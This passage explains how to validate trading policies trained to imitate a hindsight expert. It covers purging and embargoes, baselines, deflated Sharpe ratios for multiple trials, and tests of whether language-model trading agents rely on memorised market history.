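The policy's inputs at 12:30 on Wednesday are probably much like those at 11:30, and the 24-hour windows behind the two labels overlap by 23 hours. Even if prices follow a random walk, such labels agree 91% of the time. A network that memorises its last training labels will therefore seem to predict the first hours of the test.

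López de Prado (2017), in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, gives two remedies. *Purging* removes training examples whose labels overlap in time with test labels. An *embargo* also removes training examples just after the test, because their inputs may resemble test inputs. The table applies both to a test that ends at noon on Friday, with training data before and after it.

| Period | Use |
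|---|---|
| Before Tuesday noon | Training |
| Tuesday noon to Wednesday noon | Purged, because the labels depend on test prices |
| Wednesday noon to Friday noon | Test |
| Friday noon to Saturday noon | Purged, because the last test labels depend on these prices |
| Saturday noon to Monday noon | Embargo |
| After Monday noon | Training |

The two-day embargo follows López de Prado's suggestion of about 1% of the record, assumed here to be 200 days long. If the test imitates live trading, all the training data comes before the test period and only the first three rows apply. Purging then removes only labels that a live trader could not have used, since at noon on Wednesday nobody knows the labels for the previous 24 hours.

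*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) recommends a longer gap: the length of the label plus two to three times the period over which the data stays correlated. For a 24-hour label and a six-hour correlation period, the gap is 36 to 42 hours. The paper also warns against shuffling examples with overlapping labels before splitting them, because nearly every test example would then have close neighbours in the training set.

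The prophetic expert's labels depend on prices up to the end of the day. For example, a "buy" label that marks Wednesday's low at 10:00 implies that the price will not go lower that afternoon. If the data were split at noon, purging would have to remove the whole morning, so it is simpler to split the data between days.

### How well the history predicts the labels

The second check is to measure the clone's label accuracy in the later period, separately for each time of day. The right baseline is the accuracy of a clone trained and tested on the random walk. In the eight-path example, such a clone matches 81% of the labels, including every label at the close, but earns nothing. Only accuracy above this baseline could reflect a real pattern in the market.

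The tester should then weight each decision by the difference in profit between the two actions. The table shows the effect in the earlier example where the price rises by 1 with probability 0.9 and falls by 20 with probability 0.1.

| Policy | Label accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 90% | 31% | −1.1 |
| Always short | 10% | 69% | 1.1 |

For a policy that is always long or short by one unit and pays no fees, weighted accuracy determines the profit:

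average profit = (2 × weighted accuracy − 1) × average size of the price move

Such a policy breaks even at 50% weighted accuracy. Calculating this accuracy by time of day shows when the policy makes money. If a position lasts for several steps, the stake should depend on how the policy would manage the position, because the hindsight table is calculated as if every later decision were perfect.

The predictability of returns also limits the Sharpe ratio. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) derives a ceiling that, in its simplest form, is:

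annual Sharpe ratio ≤ √(2 × n × g × ln 2)

Here n is the number of independent bets a year, and g is the information gained about the return on each bet, in bits. If all daily moves are the same size and a policy predicts their direction correctly 55% of the time, g is 0.007 and the ceiling is about 1.6. A Sharpe ratio of 3 requires 0.026 bits a day, or correct predictions on about 59% of days. A backtest result far above the ceiling is probably due to a leak or luck. The calculation has to use returns, because hindsight labels can be predictable even when returns are not.

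### Four policies on the same later period

The third check compares four policies on data that comes after all the training data:

| Policy | Training |
|---|---|
| Pure clone | The expert's actions |
| Reward-only policy | Profits from its own simulated trades |
| Forecast with a simple trading rule | Later price changes |
| Combined system | The expert's guidance and its own profits |

The contribution of hindsight is the difference in performance between the combined system and the reward-only policy. The two must have the same network, inputs, fees and training time, and the programmer must try as many settings for one as for the other. Otherwise, the combined system could perform better only because the programmer spent longer tuning the weight on imitation.

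Even in a fair comparison, an extra training target might help regardless of what the labels contain, as probably happened in the robot-arm experiment. To test this, a further run can give each training day the labels of another day, which preserves the usual times of highs and lows but breaks the link with that day's prices. If the combined system does equally well with these labels, it was not learning from the expert's choices. In Wang's similar control for news, giving agents headlines about the wrong company lowered their returns by an average of 2.2 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −5.3 to 1.1, so the correct headlines had no clear benefit.

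The pure clone shows how much money imitation makes or loses on its own, and the gap between it and the combined system shows what training on rewards adds. If the forecast with a simple rule does as well as the combined system, the programmer needs neither the expert nor reinforcement learning.

Each policy needs several training runs. In Wang's experiments, two runs of the same model with different random seeds differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. With that much variation, it takes about 19 pairs of runs to bring the standard error of an average difference down to 1.5 points. But more seeds don't reduce the uncertainty from testing in a single market period. If two policies each have a daily volatility of 1% and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their annual returns is still 7 points.

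The comparison should also include simple trading rules and a buy-and-hold portfolio. A trend-following rule earned 19.0% in Wang's 2026 test period and 67.4% in 2020, more than any of the language-model agents. Holding equal amounts of the 56 stocks in the test earned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 earned 17.2%. The 56 stocks did better partly because Wang chose companies that are large today, which introduced hindsight into the test. Exposure to the market and to common investment styles accounted for 78% of the return in Wang's median run, and none of the 91 runs had a statistically significant profit beyond it.

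All the policies should pay realistic costs and trade at prices they could have obtained. Wang charges 0.05% per order, a tenth of the overnight price gap, and an amount for market impact:

daily volatility × √(order size ÷ average daily volume)

For a stock with 2% daily volatility, an order for 1% of the daily volume costs 0.2% in market impact, four times the flat fee. Trade timing can matter as much as the fee. A simple headline rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, because this let the rule trade on evening news at the closing price from that afternoon. It lost 0.07% when it traded at the next opening price instead.

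### The expert's profit as an upper bound

The fourth step is to report the hindsight expert's profit over the same period, but only as an upper bound. A good policy may earn only a tiny fraction of it, and that fraction isn't comparable across markets because the bound rises with volatility.

To give a valid upper bound on the policies' profit, the expert must have the same fees and position limits as the policies and be free to trade as often as they do. The prophetic expert opens and closes one position a day, so its profit isn't a bound for a policy that can trade after every price. On the eight coin-toss paths it earns 2 on average, while an expert that takes the right position before each move earns 3. The dynamic-programming table described earlier gives the correct bound.

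A policy that earns more than the bound must be exploiting an error in the simulation, and one that earns almost as much probably has access to future prices. The policy that received the day's average price earned 58% of the bound on a random walk.

### Correcting for the number of variants tried

A programmer may try hundreds of combinations of labels, inputs and training settings and report the best. Nikolopoulos simulated this with strategies that had no skill. Each score below is the absolute value of the average profit divided by its standard error. A score above 1.96 counts as statistically significant.

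| Strategies tried | Best score | Same strategy on new data | Chance that the best looks significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

Testing the policy on new data removes the inflation from its results, as long as the programmer uses that data only once. If the programmer chooses among variants by their results on the test period, that period becomes training data.

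The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced, corrects for repeated trials. It first estimates the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach by luck:

S₀ = s × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ, and e is about 2.718. The second step estimates the probability that the chosen strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above S₀:

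Φ((S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1) × S² / 4))

S is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio and T is the number of returns. S and S₀ must be for a single period, such as a day. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is higher when extreme returns are more common.

*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives an example in which a programmer tries 100 strategies, whose annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. The best has a ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, and its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. Luck alone would be expected to produce a best ratio of 1.79. The probability that the strategy's true ratio exceeds this threshold is 90%, below the usual standard of 95%. If the programmer had tried only this strategy, the threshold would be zero and the probability almost 100%.

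The threshold rises quickly with shorter tests and more trials. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which had 545 trials and 139 test days, the threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year, and none of the strategies came near it. In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), the best of 901 versions of a strategy for trading Pepsi and Coca-Cola shares had a probability of only 42%. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues cite a limit of 45 variations for five years of daily data. By the formula above, the best of 45 worthless strategies would have an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 1 over that period.

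The trial count should include abandoned variants, which are easy to forget, so *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) has the search system record every trial automatically. Similar variants count for less than independent ones, but it is hard to estimate how much less. In one of Nikolopoulos's simulations, 400 settings of a machine-learning model were so correlated that they seemed equivalent to about three independent trials. Yet the best score averaged 2.56, nearly twice what three independent trials would produce.

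### Language models that remember the test period

The random-walk check can't detect whether a language model has memorized real market history, because the simulated prices never appeared in its training text. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that restricting the model to documents from before each trade doesn't help either.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents based on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their performance in six months of 2021 and six months of 2024, when the market rose by similar amounts (13.79% and 13.35%). In the later period, the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. This fits the idea that the agents had relied on memory, but the evidence is weak because the test covered only one period on each side of the cutoff and all five agents used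 the same model.

Li and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing important events or replacing prices with random walks. The agents still made the same prediction in 69% to 82% of cases, which suggests that they relied too little on the inputs, whether or not memory was the reason.

Wang's results from 2026 show that a model can remember prices without trading better. Given only stock names and dates in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna made guesses about how the stocks had moved that had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero. But when the model also received market data, real names did not improve its forecasts. Across 43 pairs of runs, agents given real names and dates earned 1.3 percentage points more than agents given disguised ones, and they also held more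 of the market.

Whether memory helps seems to depend on the task. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) developed a statistical test for lookahead bias and applied it to forecasts based on financial text, including forecasts of companies' investment from their earnings calls. The paper concluded that memory accounted for a "non-trivial share" of the apparent predictive ability.

The safest test period starts after the training-data cutoff of every language model in the pipeline, including any model that scores the news or writes explanations for the training examples. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) notes that each new model shortens the period available for such tests, so it uses older data with the identifying details hidden. It also runs ten programs on that data to check whether the hidden identities can be recovered.
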